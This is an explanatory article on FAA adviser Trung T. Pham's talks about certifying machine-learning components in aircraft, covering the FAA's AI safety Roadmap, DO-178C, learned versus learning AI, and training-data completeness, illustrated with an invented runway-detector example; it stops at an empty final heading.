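# Trung T. Pham's talks on assuring the safety of AI in aviation

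## Who Trung Pham is and where Pham has spoken

Trung T. Pham is an engineer who advises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. The FAA certifies aircraft and regulates aviation safety in the United States. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which developers fit a program to data instead of writing out its rules. Pham led the work on the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the agency released in August 2024. Safety assurance means the activities and evidence that justify judging a system's risks acceptable.

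Pham earned bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in electrical and computer engineering at Rice University in Houston. According to the FAA biography *Trung Pham, Ph.D*, last updated in February 2026, Pham processed seismic signals for oil exploration, did engineering work on the Space Station Program at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and held professorships in Houston, in Chile and at the US Air Force Academy. Pham taught control theory, AI and neural networks in Houston, according to the Digital Avionics Systems Conference's *Conference Program* (2024). Pham joined the FAA in June 2022. In *I’m Here to Learn*, a trade-press interview from late 2024, Pham told Rick Adams that going "from a developer to a regulator" was challenging but enjoyable.

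The post is advisory. *Technical Discipline*, the FAA's page on the position, describes the work as research and knowledge about how aviation systems may use machine learning and how to evaluate learned components alongside aircraft software. David Boulter, then the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, signed the Roadmap's foreword, and Pham told Adams that upper management approved the release. Pham's statements are therefore expert opinion from inside the agency, and an applicant (a company that asks the FAA to approve an aircraft or a piece of equipment) cannot treat them as rules.

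### How the FAA approves aircraft software

The Roadmap describes the FAA's rules for aircraft systems as performance-based, meaning that a system must perform its intended function and must not introduce an unacceptable hazard. The rules leave most of the method open, so the applicant needs a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. Industry standards supply many of these methods.

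Engineers first set requirements for the whole aircraft and ask what would happen if each function failed. They pass the requirements down to the systems that perform those functions, and then to each system's items, the single components inside it. An item can be a piece of software. Engineers then check each item, the system that contains it, and finally the aircraft. In the September 2024 slides *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024) kept this structure for AI, so applicants must show compliance at the item, system and aircraft levels.

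The more harm a failure could do, the more evidence the applicant must provide. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an American non-profit that develops technical guidance for aviation. It has five levels, from Level A, the highest, for software whose failure could contribute to the loss of the aircraft, to Level E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. At higher levels, the developer must meet more objectives, and someone other than the developer must check more of them. The FAA applies the same principle more widely and calls it the "safety continuum".

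DO-178C also requires developers to trace their code. They refine the software's requirements into more detailed ones, write code to meet those, and keep a record linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. Reviewers can also use the record to trace any piece of code back to the requirement that called for it. For example, a hypothetical requirement that a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up would be linked to a comparison with 500 in the source code, and to one test just above that height and one just below. Code with no requirement behind it is a concern because it may make the aircraft do something nobody asked for. At the stricter levels, developers must also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised.

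At a webinar in August 2024, Pham said that existing regulations and standards such as DO-178C had contributed to the aviation industry's good safety record, according to RTCA's *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024).

### A runway detector

At a workshop in Paris, Pham (2025), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, gave runway recognition as the first example of supervised learning, or training on inputs paired with correct answers. The software finds a runway's location in a camera picture to guide a precision landing. This example shows where the system runs into difficulty. Pham's slides don't describe the design further, so the details that follow are an illustration.

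Suppose the aircraft must touch down on the correct runway, in line with its center. The landing system must then determine where the aircraft is relative to that runway, and the detector, an item within the system, must mark the runway's four corners in each picture to within a stated error. None of these requirements depends on AI. An engineer could meet the last one by writing rules by hand about pale edges that converge with distance and the markings at the threshold. A reviewer could then trace the code for each rule.

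A machine-learning team instead collects many pictures, and people mark the corners in each one. Training software feeds the pictures to a neural network, compares the network's answers with the marked corners, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the errors are small enough, and then the team freezes the weights and installs the network. The weights contain whatever rule the detector uses to tell a runway from a taxiway or a road.

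The code that runs the network is short and quite general. Pham (2023), in *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*, put an example on the screen for the FAA's research advisers: three nested loops that go through the network layer by layer and neuron by neuron. In outline, each neuron computes

output of neuron *j* = activation( Σ over *k* of weight(*k*, *j*) × output of neuron *k* in the previous layer )

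where the activation is a fixed formula applied to the sum. There is nothing in the loops about runways. Pham's Paris examples also include a system that watches a pilot's face for fatigue, and a simple network for that job could run on the same loops with different weights. A reviewer who starts from "mark the corners to within the stated error" and follows the trace down arrives at a multiplication. Tests of the code do not help much either. A single picture can send the computer through every line of the loops, and it gives almost no information about how the detector will perform at dusk or over snow.

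On the same slides, Pham concluded that DO-178C "can only verify that the codes represent the computational algorithm" of a network. According to Pham, the standard cannot verify that the network's configuration fits the training data or that its parameters satisfy the functional requirements, and it cannot enforce protection of the code and parameter values. For the runway detector, the serious gap is that the standard cannot verify that the functional requirements are met, since flawless code can still run a badly trained network. A good fit to the training data would not close this gap, because a network can fit every picture in a collection taken in clear weather and still fail in haze.

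The standard is still useful, and the slide happens to contain an example of a fault it could help catch. The printed loop mixes up two indices, so it does not read the previous layer's outputs as a working network would. This hardly matters in an illustration, but in a real product, comparing the code with the algorithm would catch this kind of fault.

The FAA says that conventional techniques assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. On its page about Pham's post, the FAA goes further and states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", but that sentence follows a remark about systems that keep improving in service and may apply only to them. In Paris, Pham proposed that verification of an item's requirements should not depend on how the developer chose to build the item.

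### The Roadmap and its principles

The Roadmap is a plan for developing methods. The trade publication AIN reported in *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that it was 31 pages long and came four years after the first such roadmap from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA's European counterpart. The FAA's Roadmap covers AI in aircraft and related systems for use in flight, as well as AI used to improve safety, for instance by finding early signs of trouble in operating data. It does not cover the ethical use of AI. The FAA sets out guiding principles and then lists next steps in five areas: collaboration with industry and other authorities, the readiness of its own workforce, assuring the safety of AI, using AI for safety, and research.

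Pham's slides list six guiding principles. One of them depends on the distinction between learned AI, a model that is trained before it enters service and does not change afterwards, and learning AI, which continues to change in operation. The table shows Pham's list from September 2024 next to the headings in the Roadmap.

| Principle on Pham's slides | Pham's note beside it, in substance | Nearest heading in the Roadmap |
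|---|---|---|
| Focus on safety | The FAA has authority to regulate only safety | Focus on Safety Assurance and Safety Enhancements |
| Do not personify AI | AI is an engineering tool and not an intelligent being | Avoid Personification |
| Differentiate between learned AI and learning AI | Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms; learning AI can go on learning in operation | Differentiate Between Learned and Learning AI |
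| Use as much existing regulation as possible | Applicants show compliance at item, system and aircraft levels | Work Within the Aviation Ecosystem |
| Incremental approach | Move from specific projects to general understanding, and from low to high criticality | Take an Incremental Approach; Leverage the Safety Continuum |
| FAA/industry collaboration | The FAA and industry identify and evaluate means of compliance | Leverage Industry Consensus Standards |

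The Roadmap has seven principles and Pham has six. The difference is mostly in grouping, because Pham includes the safety continuum in the incremental approach. The last row is a looser match, because an agency can collaborate with industry without adopting the standards that industry writes. On the next slide, Pham gave a different list of six, which includes the safety continuum and industry standards but omits collaboration and the distinction between learned and learning AI. The Paris slides returned to the first list. Where the count matters, the published Roadmap is authoritative. The human factors subcommittee of the FAA's research advisers also counted seven, in comments that the FAA (2025) reproduced in its reply.

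### Public appearances

Pham's earliest traceable talks were to the Research, Engineering and Development Advisory Committee (REDAC), the outside experts who advise the FAA on research and who recommended in 2022 that the agency write a roadmap. Slides survive from three briefings. Pham gave the first, *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (Pham, 2023), to the aircraft safety subcommittee and the second, in April 2023, to the full committee. The third was for the subcommittee on airspace operations, and the *Fall 2024 REDAC NAS Ops Agenda* (FAA, 2024) scheduled 45 minutes for it.

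The slides show Pham's written wording but not what Pham said while presenting them. In the September 2024 slides for the subcommittee, Pham asked "Can AI be used to assure the safety of AI systems?" under the heading "Vision", but the slides don't include an answer. The Paris slides open with a disclaimer limiting the talk to "an engineering perspective" on what the technology can and cannot do, so they are weak evidence of FAA policy except where they repeat the Roadmap.

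The interview is the fullest source for Pham's reasoning because Adams printed it as questions and answers, with some editorial explanations in brackets. RTCA's account of the webinar needs more care because RTCA attributes only some of the points to Pham by name. It makes others in its own voice, including the statement that developers will always bear responsibility for their products, which is consistent with what Pham has argued elsewhere.

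The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, held the Paris workshop on using AI to process safety data. ICAO's *Safety workshop on use of artificial intelligence for safety data processing* (2025) scheduled Pham for an hour, and ICAO (2025) reported 40 participants from 23 states.

Only listings are available for the remaining events. In October 2024, Pham was scheduled to appear on a panel at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in San Diego, which the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) helps to run. The organizers' description of the panel in the program refers to an "inability to assure AI or ML components" to the level that safety-critical systems require. The page for a panel at an Asia-Pacific safety summit, *Practical Safety Implementations of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists Pham among five panelists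 but not in the row of speakers at the top, so it does not establish who attended. Baylor University's *Dr. Trung Pham visit from FAA* (2025) contains only a biography.

| Date | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REDAC subcommittee on aircraft safety | Slides by Pham |
| April 12, 2023 | Full REDAC | Slides by Pham |
| August 2024 | RTCA webinar | Summary by RTCA, with a link to a recording |
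| September 4, 2024 | REDAC subcommittee on airspace operations | Slides by Pham; agenda |
| October 2, 2024 | Digital Avionics Systems Conference, San Diego | Listing and biography in the program |
| Late 2024 | Interview published by Halldale | Questions and answers, edited by Adams |
| May 13, 2025 | ICAO workshop, Paris | Slides by Pham; agenda |
| July 17, 2025 | Asia-Pacific safety summit | Listing only |
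| September 26, 2025 (date on the page) | Visit to Baylor University | Notice with a biography |

The table has no entry for 2026. The agenda for the joint FAA and EASA safety conference that June, in AAAE's *FAA-EASA International Aviation Safety Conference* (2026), does not list Pham, but it lists two appearances by Bruce DeCleene, director of the office of senior technical experts named on Pham's Paris slides.

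## Why Pham treats AI as an engineering component

The principle against personifying AI supports most of the other principles on Pham's slides. If AI is a part of the aircraft, people remain responsible for it, the FAA can judge it as it judges other parts, and much of the existing regulation can stay.

### Who is responsible

When Adams asked about the rule against personification, Pham used car navigation as an example. A voice tells the driver to turn left, but the driver decides whether to turn, and after an accident the driver or the car's owner pays for the damage. Pham did not want people to treat the navigation unit as a co-pilot that shares the blame: "It is an intelligent software, but it's not an intelligent being". Pham expected cockpit software to become more lifelike, perhaps with a hologram in the next seat, but said the pilot would still be responsible for operating the aircraft.

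Responsibility here means having to answer for a result, for instance by paying for damage or showing a regulator that a design is safe. Software can do neither, so a company that assigns a duty to "the AI" has in effect assigned it to nobody and must name a person or firm before the aircraft flies. This reasoning does not depend on how capable the software is, and Pham was willing to call it intelligent.

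The car example suits software that gives advice better than software that acts, because a pilot landing in fog may have nothing to check the runway detector against. The FAA Roadmap addresses this case, stating that when automation takes over a task, responsibility "shifts from the human operator to the system designer". Pham's answer and the FAA's policy both keep responsibility with people, but they could assign it to different people after the same accident.

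The FAA's second reason for the rule was that a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would. A tired co-pilot slows down or asks for help, but a network might mark the corners of a road with as much confidence as those of a runway. So under the Roadmap, AI may perform autopilot functions but cannot be a co-pilot or take part in crew resource management, in which crew members share work and check one another. The FAA also avoided writing about "trust" in AI.

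EASA calls the middle of its three levels of AI application "human–AI teaming", according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an industry comparison of EASA and the FAA by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. This term encourages the comparison with a colleague that the FAA wants pilots to avoid, though the label does not make the software liable for anything.

In Paris, Pham divided responsibility for supervised learning among four groups. The faults in the last column are invented examples involving the runway detector.

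| Group | Responsibility on Pham's slide | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of training software | Learning assurance | A programming error adjusts some weights in the wrong direction |
| Developers of neural network models | The model's functionality and behavior | The team collected no pictures of runways under snow |
| Implementers of the models | The final software that goes into the aircraft | Rounding the weights to fit the onboard computer moves the marked corners |
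| Applicants | The safety of an aircraft with AI systems in it | The landing system keeps following the detector after it has lost the runway |

The first row is the least settled. Learning assurance is also EASA's term, and Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the result meets its requirements and handles new inputs. This work covers the data and the finished model, which the maker of a general-purpose training program may never see. That maker may also have no dealings with the FAA. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible, and to qualify it only if they want credit for it.

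Pham's list is more useful for locating a fault than for deciding whom the FAA can hold responsible. The applicant seeks approval, and in the Roadmap the FAA held companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, however they produced the evidence.

### Safety and ethics

Pham's 2024 and 2025 slides both include the line that the FAA "only has authority to regulate Safety". Adams asked why the FAA had left out ethics when EASA had not. Pham replied that regulating the use of AI had been assigned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that only a small portion reached the FAA, whose authority covers aviation safety. This is a loose description of NIST, which writes standards and guidance but does not regulate AI users. Pham's point about the FAA's authority does not depend on it.

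Pham then compared two uses of image recognition. Police may use it to identify suspects, and if developers have tuned it to work better for one group than another, it may wrongly identify people from the second group. Pham called that an ethical problem. In aviation, similar software could recognize an airport and stop a pilot from landing at the wrong one in a city with two large airports, such as Houston, which has Hobby and George Bush. Pham asked why anyone should care if the software treats the two airports differently, provided its minimum performance is good enough for safety.

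Suppose the software must recognize the airport on at least 99.0% of approaches. The figures below are invented, and the averages assume equal traffic at the two airports.

| | Hobby | Bush | Average | At least 99.0% at each airport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Detector B | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.2% | No |

In 10,000 approaches to each airport, Detector A misses Hobby 80 times and Bush 20 times, so it is four times as likely to miss Hobby, but it still passes. Detector B also averages above 99.0%, but it performs too poorly at Hobby. The minimum must therefore apply to each airport separately, a detail Pham did not discuss. An applicant who reported only the average could hide a dangerous weakness, so a safety engineer has reason to compare the rates across airports even if nobody requires them to be equal.

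Pham was less certain whether the FAA could also require equal rates of recognition from a component that meets the minimum. Pham said "we don't know if we have the authority" and called the matter "an ongoing debate".

The debate becomes harder when the software recognizes people. The FAA gave the example of a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnicities than for others. It treated this as a safety matter and wrote that the designer must show that the monitor works for all pilots "without unfair advantages". If the monitor had Detector A's figures, with two groups of pilots in place of the two airports and missed medical emergencies in place of missed airports, it would pass Pham's test even though one group would have four times as many missed emergencies. The FAA did not define "unfair advantages" closely enough to settle whether that is acceptable. A remit limited to safety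 excludes questions about jobs or privacy, but not this one, because the unfairness would make one group less safe than the other.

EASA takes a broader approach. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) is subtitled "Human-centric approach to AI in aviation", and Bezzecchi and colleagues connect EASA's emphasis on trustworthy AI with the European Union's AI Act. Pham named ethics as the point on which the FAA and EASA differ, but attributed the difference to the FAA's lack of legal authority, not to a view that ethical questions have no place in aviation.

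Pham cited Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, for the wider American policy. In September 2024, Pham presented the order's eight principles alongside those of the Roadmap. The order's principles included safety and security, as well as equity and civil rights, privacy, and support for workers. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. This removed the broader policy that Pham had cited on ethics, but it did not change the argument about the FAA's remit, because the agency's authority over aviation safety did not come from the order.

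In Paris four months later, Pham repeated that the FAA could regulate only safety. But a closing slide listed ethics, along with safety and trustworthiness, among the new considerations that AI systems and analyses must satisfy "according to how it is used". The audience was international and the talk also covered data analysis, so Pham may have been describing the field in general.

### The case for existing rules

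Pham's argument for reusing regulation starts with how engineers set requirements. They derive an item's requirements from the system level, as with the runway detector, regardless of the developer's method. In Paris, Pham concluded that verification should not depend on the method either, and connected this with the FAA's effort to use as much existing regulation and guidance as possible.

The FAA's rules for aircraft systems suit this approach because they specify the results a system must achieve. The FAA noted that the same performance-based regulations had worked when software first entered aircraft designs, and it expected them to be adequate for learned AI. It also wrote that AI should fit into the aviation context, not the reverse.

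Manufacturers have reason to agree with Pham, since they already know the existing system. The Aerospace Industries Association wants regulators to introduce new rules only where they identify "genuine gaps". Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports on an industry panel where one speaker called today's systems "math" and machine learning "an implementation choice", which is close to Pham's view of AI as a component.

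The argument has a weak step, however, because two designs can share a requirement but need different evidence before they can be trusted. Suppose a hand-written detector and a network both pass the same 1,000 test pictures. A reviewer can read the detector's rules and judge how it will handle untested pictures, but the network has no such rules to read. Passing the tests therefore gives less reassurance about the network, unless other evidence makes up the difference.

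The existing guidance also depends considerably on the developer's method. NASA's Goodloe described the approved guidelines as "very process oriented" in *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*. Verification that ignored how the developer built the item would fit the FAA's regulations but depart from DO-178C.

### From the Overarching Properties to three levels of assurance

Pham had earlier put more weight on a different framework. In February 2023, Pham wrote that certification "is focused on the three overarching properties". The FAA developed these with NASA and industry as a general basis for approval that would not prescribe a particular development process. The Roadmap cites an account by C. Michael Holloway of NASA. In outline, they are:

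- **Intended function**, or intent: the behavior that the developers have defined is correct and complete, given what the users actually want.
- **Correctness**: the implementation behaves as defined under the operating conditions that engineers can foresee.
- **Acceptable safety**, or innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behavior does not require has no unacceptable effect.

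For the runway detector, intended function concerns whether locating the runway's four corners within the stated error is enough for a safe landing. Correctness concerns whether the network finds the corners that accurately. Acceptable safety is harder to show. A reviewer of ordinary software can look for code that no requirement calls for, but nobody can point to the weights that make a network respond to a road. The FAA called acceptable safety, or innocuity, the largest challenge for AI.

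Pham's research plans in February 2023 followed the same division. Universities would look for efficient computations to evaluate intended function and correctness. Work with other government bodies would address acceptable safety through runtime assurance. In this approach, a monitor checks a system's output during operation and can restrict that output or switch to a backup.

By September 2024 the emphasis had changed. Pham wrote that applicants must demonstrate compliance with software development assurance at the item, system and aircraft levels, and mentioned the Overarching Properties only under research. The Paris slides repeated the three levels and omitted the properties. In the Roadmap, the FAA kept the properties as a "conceptual framework" and described continuing work with NASA and industry on case studies.

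Pham gave no reason for the change, which was only partial. Reusing existing certification schemes was already a goal in February 2023, and requiring verification that does not depend on the developer's method preserves much of what made the Overarching Properties attractive. The change matters to applicants because the three levels belong to a process that aircraft companies already follow, whereas the properties would require each company to build an argument for its own product.

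Pham also went from calling AI an "engineering tool" in September 2024 to calling it an "engineering component" in Paris. "Component" suits this argument better because a component goes into the aircraft and has requirements to meet. In aviation software, "tool" usually means a program that helps engineers build or check other software, and tools have their own standard.

### Gaps in the current methods

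The FAA's own documents contain the most direct challenge to reuse. The FAA page about Pham's post rules out relying on traditional design assurance, but that statement may apply only to systems that keep changing in service. The Roadmap is clearly not limited to those systems, because the FAA wrote in it that "existing software and complex hardware guidance is not adequate" for learned AI.

The FAA explained that the most detailed level of requirements for a trained network is the network itself, and that the designer can't derive its weights from the requirement above. The FAA added that engineers may also struggle to analyze the effects of failures, because a network's abnormal behavior may not be "identifiable" in advance.

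Industry had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier. In April 2021, a joint committee of SAE International, an American standards organization, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, published a statement of concerns about AI. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, describes three gaps the committee identified. Current methods assume that engineers work from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, while machine learning works from data. They also assume that people can understand and audit the design, and that source code traces back to the functions the aircraft needs.

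Bezzecchi and colleagues also cite an integration problem from the same statement. Developers usually describe a network's performance in probabilities, and engineers must account for that uncertainty when they connect the network to conventional equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the committee's concerns.

The committee's draft standard leaves the existing system-level standards unchanged and adds a process for the machine-learning part. The committee and Pham agree that the upper levels can stay and that the problem is at the lowest level.

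### What new methods can supply

The best reply to these objections is that the existing rules can specify what an applicant must show, while new means of compliance provide ways to show it. This distinction also explains how the FAA could call its regulations adequate and its software guidance inadequate in the same document.

The FAA already works this way with other technology. According to the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), an applicant who wants pilots to enter data by voice may need an accepted means of compliance with two general rules, one on intended function and one on the effects of failures. The entry does not mention AI or call for a new rule about speech. But if the existing standards are inadequate for a novel feature, the FAA can issue special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

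For machine learning, the FAA has begun to describe what the new evidence might look like. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that in meetings with industry it set out six characteristics of a trained model. Applied to the runway detector, they would be:

- **Precision**: how closely the marked corners agree with those in the data used to build the model.
- **Behavior**: what the detector does inside and outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work.
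- **Expected error**: how far off the corners are likely to be in new pictures.
- **Level of confidence**: how good the detector's output is, as a statistical estimate.
- **Sensitivity**: how far the corners move if the picture changes slightly.
- **Data completeness**: whether the data cover the valid inputs.

Applicants would set requirements for these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. This evidence about the finished product is close to what Pham argued for in Paris. The FAA has criticized the committee's draft standard for concentrating on the development process.

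One project has already followed this route. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaced an algorithm that needed more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper, a document that records how a project will resolve a certification question. Cofer, who co-wrote the paper, works for Collins, so this is partly the company's account, but the approval shows that the existing system can accommodate a neural network.

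The case was fairly easy because the function was advisory and Collins developed it to Level D, the second-lowest of the five software levels. At that level, DO-178C requires much less tracing and does not require developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, so the gaps that worried the committee mattered less.

Engineers can also use the older algorithm to calculate the right altitude for as many situations as they like and compare the network's outputs with the results. Goodloe distinguished cases like this, where conventional methods work and machine learning is merely more efficient or better, from cases where the only specification is a large dataset. Goodloe considered the second kind the major unsolved problem and doubted that runtime assurance would help, since a monitor also needs a specification to check against. The runway detector falls somewhere between the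 two, because engineers can specify how accurate the corners must be but not every way a runway may look.

More testing helps only up to a point. Suppose a detector fails on a fraction *p* of independent trials that represent real operations. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the applicant needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which is roughly

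*n* = 3 / *p*

About 300 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of 1%. For failures that could destroy a large airliner, the usual target is about one in a billion flight hours. The same calculation then requires three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Conventional software cannot pass such a test either, which is one reason the industry came to rely on disciplined development and traceable code. A trained network cannot provide that evidence in the same form. Pham's approach needs a substitute at the highest levels, but the committee's draft standard does not yet offer one because its first issue only goes up to Level C.

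## What Pham says about learning, explanation and data

The runway detector is learned AI because its weights are frozen. If it kept adjusting them in flight, it would be learning AI. The FAA has a plan for approving learned AI, but so far it has only research questions about learning AI.

### Why a frozen model is easier to approve

A reviewer can test one frozen model and apply the results to every aircraft that carries a copy. The FAA wrote that with learning AI "it is not possible to qualify each version". If 100 aircraft each landed five times a day and updated their detectors after every landing, they would produce 500 untested versions a day.

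Developers can still improve a learned model by recording data in service, training a new version on the ground and putting that version through safety assurance. This takes time, because any change to a frozen network reopens the whole qualification process, according to *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023, Pham showed the FAA's research advisers a recommendation that called for procedures for updating models in certified systems. The Roadmap left those procedures to future methods, which it said should be "sufficient and proportional".

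In a September 2024 talk, Pham wrote that learned AI "creates deterministic algorithms". In Paris in May 2025, Pham wrote instead that it is "not allowed to continue learning after training". Pham gave no reason for the change, but the later wording is more accurate. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. A system that keeps learning can be deterministic if the same history always leads to the same weights, and a frozen chatbot may not be deterministic, because it may pick its words partly at random. Approval is easier because the model is frozen.

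Determinism also doesn't make a model correct on inputs it has never met. Suppose the training data contain three examples, in which the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the correct outputs 0, 1 and 2. Two possible models are:

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*g*(*x*) = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

Both functions are deterministic and get all three examples right, because the extra term in *g* is zero at 0, 1 and 2. But for an input of 3, *f* gives 3 and *g* gives 9, and nothing in the data shows which is right. Similarly, a frozen detector trained without any images of snow may place a runway's corners on a snowbank. It will repeat the error every time it receives that image, so engineers can at least reproduce the failure and study it.

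In April 2023, Pham proposed replacing some AI jargon with ordinary engineering terms. "Uncertainty in learning" became "error", meaning the difference between the network's outputs and the correct outputs in the training data. By that measure, *f* and *g* both have zero error, yet an engineer should be very uncertain about their answers at 3. The new term covers only the uncertainty that developers can already measure. In Paris, Pham listed online learning, drifting models and uncertainty in machine learning beside the word "now" on a chart of the hype around new technologies. An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also found that engineers need better methods for managing uncertainty.

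### The comparison with adaptive control

Pham's approach to learning AI drew on adaptive control, a technology engineers already know. A controller compares what an aircraft is doing with what it should be doing and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers often choose its settings in advance and leave them fixed. But as Pham explained to Adams, some systems are so nonlinear that a simplified model of them holds only within a certain range, so designers let the controller adjust its own settings. Some of these adaptive controllers "fluctuate so badly" that nobody can use them. Pham proposed examining the rule by which the settings change, and doing the same for learning AI.

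A simplified example shows why this might work. Suppose a controller has one setting, *k*, whose best value is *K*. At each step, the rule moves *k* by some multiple γ of the remaining gap:

new *k* = *k* + γ(*K* − *k*)

Each step therefore multiplies the gap by (1 − γ). Starting from a gap of 8:

| γ | Gap at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Settles smoothly |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, then settles |
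| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Swings ever more widely |

A reviewer can prove that the gap closes from any starting value whenever γ is between 0 and 2, without testing every setting the controller might reach. A proof like this would cover every future version of a learning system.

The comparison suits a controller better than the runway detector. A controller can soon measure whether the aircraft did as it should, but nobody marks the runway's corners during a flight. The detector would need another source of correct answers, perhaps satellite positioning. If that source were 20 feet off, the detector would learn to be 20 feet off too, even with a perfectly stable rule. The FAA warned of systems that learn inaccurate information in this way. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), engineers have traditionally shown that a control system is safe by proving that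 it stays within a set of safe states, but vision systems and neural networks are hard to verify formally.

Research on adaptive controllers has continued with *Neural Barriers* (2026), which describes a controller that learns during operation how its model of a system differs from the system's true behavior. The method has a probabilistic bound on safety, and the learning runs separately from the control loop so that it does not slow the controller down. An earlier method had no such bound and led to safety violations because its training lagged behind events. The paper supports Pham's approach for controllers, but it does not solve the detector's problem of finding correct answers in flight.

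In late 2024, Pham said the FAA was studying learning AI "with no clear conclusion yet". The agency had given learning AI a lower priority than learned AI and said it might need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification. This limits Pham's case for reusing existing rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise argues that a one-time assessment before deployment is a poor basis for certifying a system that changes afterwards. It proposes linking each safety claim to its assumptions and checking during operation whether they still hold.

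### Explaining what a component does

Pham was mainly concerned with whether engineers could know what a network does and how well it does it, rather than why it put a corner in a particular place. Pham told Adams that, without explainability, developers could not show a component's engineering characteristics or even give a "functional description" of it. The system integrator needs that description to fit the component into a system and an aircraft.

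A pump's data sheet gives its flow rate and the temperatures it can withstand, so a buyer can design a system that uses the pump without studying its materials. A similar sheet for the runway detector might state that it locates the runway's corners to within two pixels, in daylight, from up to three miles away. The integrator could then see when the landing system must rely on something else. The sheet could list the six characteristics that the FAA has discussed with industry, such as expected error and sensitivity.

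This goal is probably easier to reach than explaining a network's inner workings, but it would be less useful after an accident. Investigators would want to know why the detector had mistaken a road for a runway, and an error rate would not help them much.

Pham said that analyzing the training data is the first step toward describing a network. The analysis can reveal what the network might have learned by mistake. If every snowy picture came from one airport, for example, the detector might be relying on that airport's buildings. But the models *f* and *g* fit the same data and behave differently, so developers must also test the finished network. Pham considered learned AI "a lot easier to address" than learning AI, whose description could go out of date with every update.

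### Four concerns about data

In Paris, Pham listed four concerns about data. The first was completeness, meaning the data should cover the whole operational design domain. A gap in the data makes a model or a statistical analysis less reliable in that part of the domain.

Uneven sampling can also shift a model. A very simple detector might adjust only one number, a correction to the height of the corners it marks. Suppose the best correction is 0 pixels in clear air and 10 in haze. Training that minimizes the average squared error settles on the average of the best corrections, so equal numbers of clear and hazy pictures give a correction of 5. If 90% of the pictures show clear air, the correction is 1, and the detector is 9 pixels off in haze. A real network can learn to treat haze separately, but common conditions still have more influence on its training. Developers may therefore include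 extra pictures of rare and dangerous conditions. Pham contrasted "normal sampling" with "over sampling" but did not define "normal".

Pham's third concern was that variables are measured on different scales. For example, an analyst might group flights by similarity and find that two flights differ by 1,000 feet in altitude and 5 miles in visibility. In the raw numbers, altitude counts far more than visibility. If the analyst divides each difference by the variable's full range, say 40,000 feet and 10 miles, the differences become 0.025 and 0.5, and visibility counts more. Pham wrote that a common scale "will eliminate bias", which is too strong. A common scale stops the choice of units from deciding the result, but it cannot supply missing pictures or correct wrong labels.

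Finally, Pham wanted developers to protect the training data from changes so that it could be audited later. If someone could alter the pictures after approval, an investigator could not tell what the developers had used to train the detector.

### Six missing combinations

An invented example shows why completeness is important. Suppose a runway detector must work in four kinds of light and five kinds of weather, on three runway surfaces, which makes 60 combinations. The developers have pictures of 54. They have none of haze or snow at night on any of the three surfaces. The detector finds the runway in 99% of pictures taken in the 54 covered combinations, but in 60% of those taken in the other six.

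If the developers draw their test pictures from the same collection, they will measure 99%. If all 60 combinations are equally common in service, the true average is:

(54 × 99% + 6 × 60%) / 60 = 95.1%

The detector fails 4.9% of the time, not the 1% measured in the tests. A million more test pictures from the same 54 combinations would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. If the missing combinations made up only 1% of flights, the average success rate would rise to 98.6%, but the detector would still miss the runway on two out of five approaches in snow or haze at night.

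In the interview, Pham said the data had to be complete, but "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement". The FAA was preparing a document on what matters in a dataset.

### Research on completeness

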